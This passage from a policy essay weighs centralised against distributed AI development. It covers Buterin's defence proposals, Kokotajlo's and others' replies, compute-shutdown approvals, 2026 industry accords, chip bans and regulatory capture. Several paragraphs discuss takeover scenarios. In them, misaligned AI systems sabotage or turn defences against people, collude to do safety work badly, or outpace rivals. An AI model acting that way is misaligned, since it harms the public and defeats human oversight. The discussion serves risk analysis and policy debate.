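Buterin concludes that this would stop even measles, but it would only just do so. Someone with measles infects an average of 12 to 18 people in a population without immunity, so dividing by 18 brings the number to 1 or slightly less. A 10-fold reduction, the lower end of Buterin's range, would still let measles spread. He also accepts that an attack with engineered diseases would be extremely dangerous whatever people did. He hopes that a good chance of partial failure would deter a powerful AI from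 attacking at all.

Defences change the comparison between ten developers and one. The table assumes that defences stop some share of the ten developers' otherwise catastrophic failures, but none of the central project's.

| Share of failures that defences stop | Combined risk from ten developers | Central control is riskier if *c* is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 4.9% | 3.9% |
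| 90% | 1.0% | 0% |

If defences stop nine failures in ten, ten developers are no more dangerous than one unprotected project. A central authority could keep the same defences and lower its own risk too, but Buterin worries that it wouldn't. If one AI becomes far more powerful than all others and is misaligned, nobody will have the means to resist it, and it could turn centrally run defences against the people they were meant to protect.

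Buterin also points to failures by central institutions related to the Covid-19 pandemic. He argues that government-funded research may have caused it, and notes that the World Health Organization (WHO) took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The origin of the virus is still disputed, but the WHO's delay shows how one body's mistake can mislead many countries at once.

### If defence comes too late

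Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that protecting potential victims is better than hunting attackers when people have the choice, but says they often don't. For example, societies deal with murder by catching murderers because giving everyone body armour isn't practical. He also fears that if the companies with the best AI are six months ahead, their misaligned systems could defeat or sabotage whatever defences others build.

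In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-induced delusions before chatbots started causing them. His point is that people seldom prepare defences in advance, even when they could. Another commenter argued that the defensive technologies in Buterin's reply would come from AI, so if all the best systems were misaligned and cooperating, they could do that work badly.

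Having many developers may be safer than having one, though it doesn't solve this if their systems share the same faults. Tom Davidson, a researcher who joined the discussion, noted that an AI takeover would need physical infrastructure that takes years to build, so a rival six months behind could catch up. Even if only one of several developers makes its AI reliable, that AI could help defend everyone. Davidson takes this as a reason to oppose a single central project. Kokotajlo doubts that any of the leading companies would make its AI reliable in a race, because safety work would slow it down too much.

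The two sides are closer on policy than this suggests. Buterin says the most compelling objection to his programme is that powerful AI may arrive within a few years, before the defences are ready. His first preference is to make users, deployers and developers of AI liable for the harm it causes. If that isn't enough, he would support the ability to switch off 90–99% of the world's AI computing power for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only if three international bodies all signed a weekly approval, which would cover every chip or none.

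Requiring three signatures limits abuse but makes mistaken shutdowns more likely. Suppose each body has an independent 5% chance of acting badly. The chance that all three wrongly let the chips run is about 1 in 8,000, while the chance that at least one wrongly stops them is 14%. This trade-off is sensible if a shutdown is temporary and a wrongful approval could be fatal. Bostrom suggests a similar safeguard for surveillance, in which several independent parties must agree before the system operates.

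### Proposals made in 2026

The White House accord of September 2026 centralises very little. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it, and the Associated Press describes it as a way for the companies to police themselves. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and each company still decides what to build. Ordinary stakes are enough to justify such steps, just as companies in other industries use audits to prevent fraud.

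Dario Amodei's September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposes three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

Embedded evaluators would give outsiders information but not control, and the case for them doesn't depend on extreme stakes either. If six companies each hosted 100 evaluators at $500,000 per evaluator per year, the program would cost $300 million a year. It would be worth that if it prevented one $1 billion accident about every three years.

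Coordinating the pace of AI development takes larger stakes to justify, because delay could postpone cures. If AI could prevent nearly all deaths, a one-month slowdown would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.06 percentage points to save as many people now alive as would die because of the delay. That is a large reduction to claim, but the comparison doesn't depend on counting future generations. An agreement to coordinate the pace would also centralise power among the companies that made it, much as a cartel does, unless governments or other outsiders supervised it.

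Some forms of global cooperation would centralise control more than others. Kokotajlo wants international coordination that would be a single power only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one. A commenter replied that any of the council's five permanent members can veto its decisions. Vetoes make abuse harder, but they also let one country block enforcement, which is what Bostrom fears.

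The AI researcher David Krueger goes further and calls for an end to the manufacture of advanced AI chips. Governments would have to enforce this on every manufacturer, so it would centralise enforcement more than any of the other proposals. Unlike licensing, it would allow nobody to make the chips, but companies that already owned many would keep their advantage.

Whether a chip ban can be justified without appealing to extreme stakes depends on the estimated probability of extinction. By the same reasoning, a ban that delayed AI's medical benefits by a year would have to lower that probability by nearly 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile for people now alive. Someone who puts the total risk at 10% could support a ban that removed a tenth of it. At the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38%, even removing the whole risk would not be enough. Justifying the ban would then require either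 a much lower estimate of the medical benefits or a large weight on future generations.

### Who gains from the warnings

Howard noted that many contributors to the licensing white paper had connections to OpenAI and Google, or to organisations funded by investors in those companies. Critics like him worry about regulatory capture, in which companies gain control over the rules meant to restrain them. Under a licensing system, newcomers need permission to compete, and established companies can afford to influence whoever grants it.

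Even an honest regulator can favour large companies by accident. A $10 million licence is 0.02% of annual revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 20% for one that earns $50 million. If investors expect the smaller company to fail, the public loses a competitor and perhaps a safer product.

Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small developers, as Illinois did for its strictest requirements. Buterin rejects the claim that California's failed SB-1047 threatened open-source AI. He points out that the bill covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, or over $10 million to adapt. He objects instead that cost thresholds soon become outdated, citing DeepSeek's V3, a highly capable model with a reported training cost of only $6 million.

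OpenAI opposed earlier state safety bills, and industry pressure reportedly weakened New York's, which doesn't fit a simple story of self-interest. A company that wanted safety rules as a barrier against smaller rivals would have had little reason to fight these bills. But a company may oppose rules that bind it and support those that mainly bind others, so each proposal needs separate scrutiny.

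A company's motives also don't show whether its warning is true. Many of the researchers who gave high estimates of the risk don't work for the leading companies, so a plot to protect OpenAI's market share doesn't explain their estimates, though the estimates may still be unreliable.

Extreme stakes make regulatory capture harder to resist. If extinction is treated as an infinite loss, any claimed reduction in risk outweighs higher prices and fewer competitors, so a company can defend almost any barrier to entry as a safety measure. If the loss is finite, a legislature can weigh how much a licence would lower the risk against how much it would reduce competition, and ask whether a security standard that applied to everyone would lower the risk as much.
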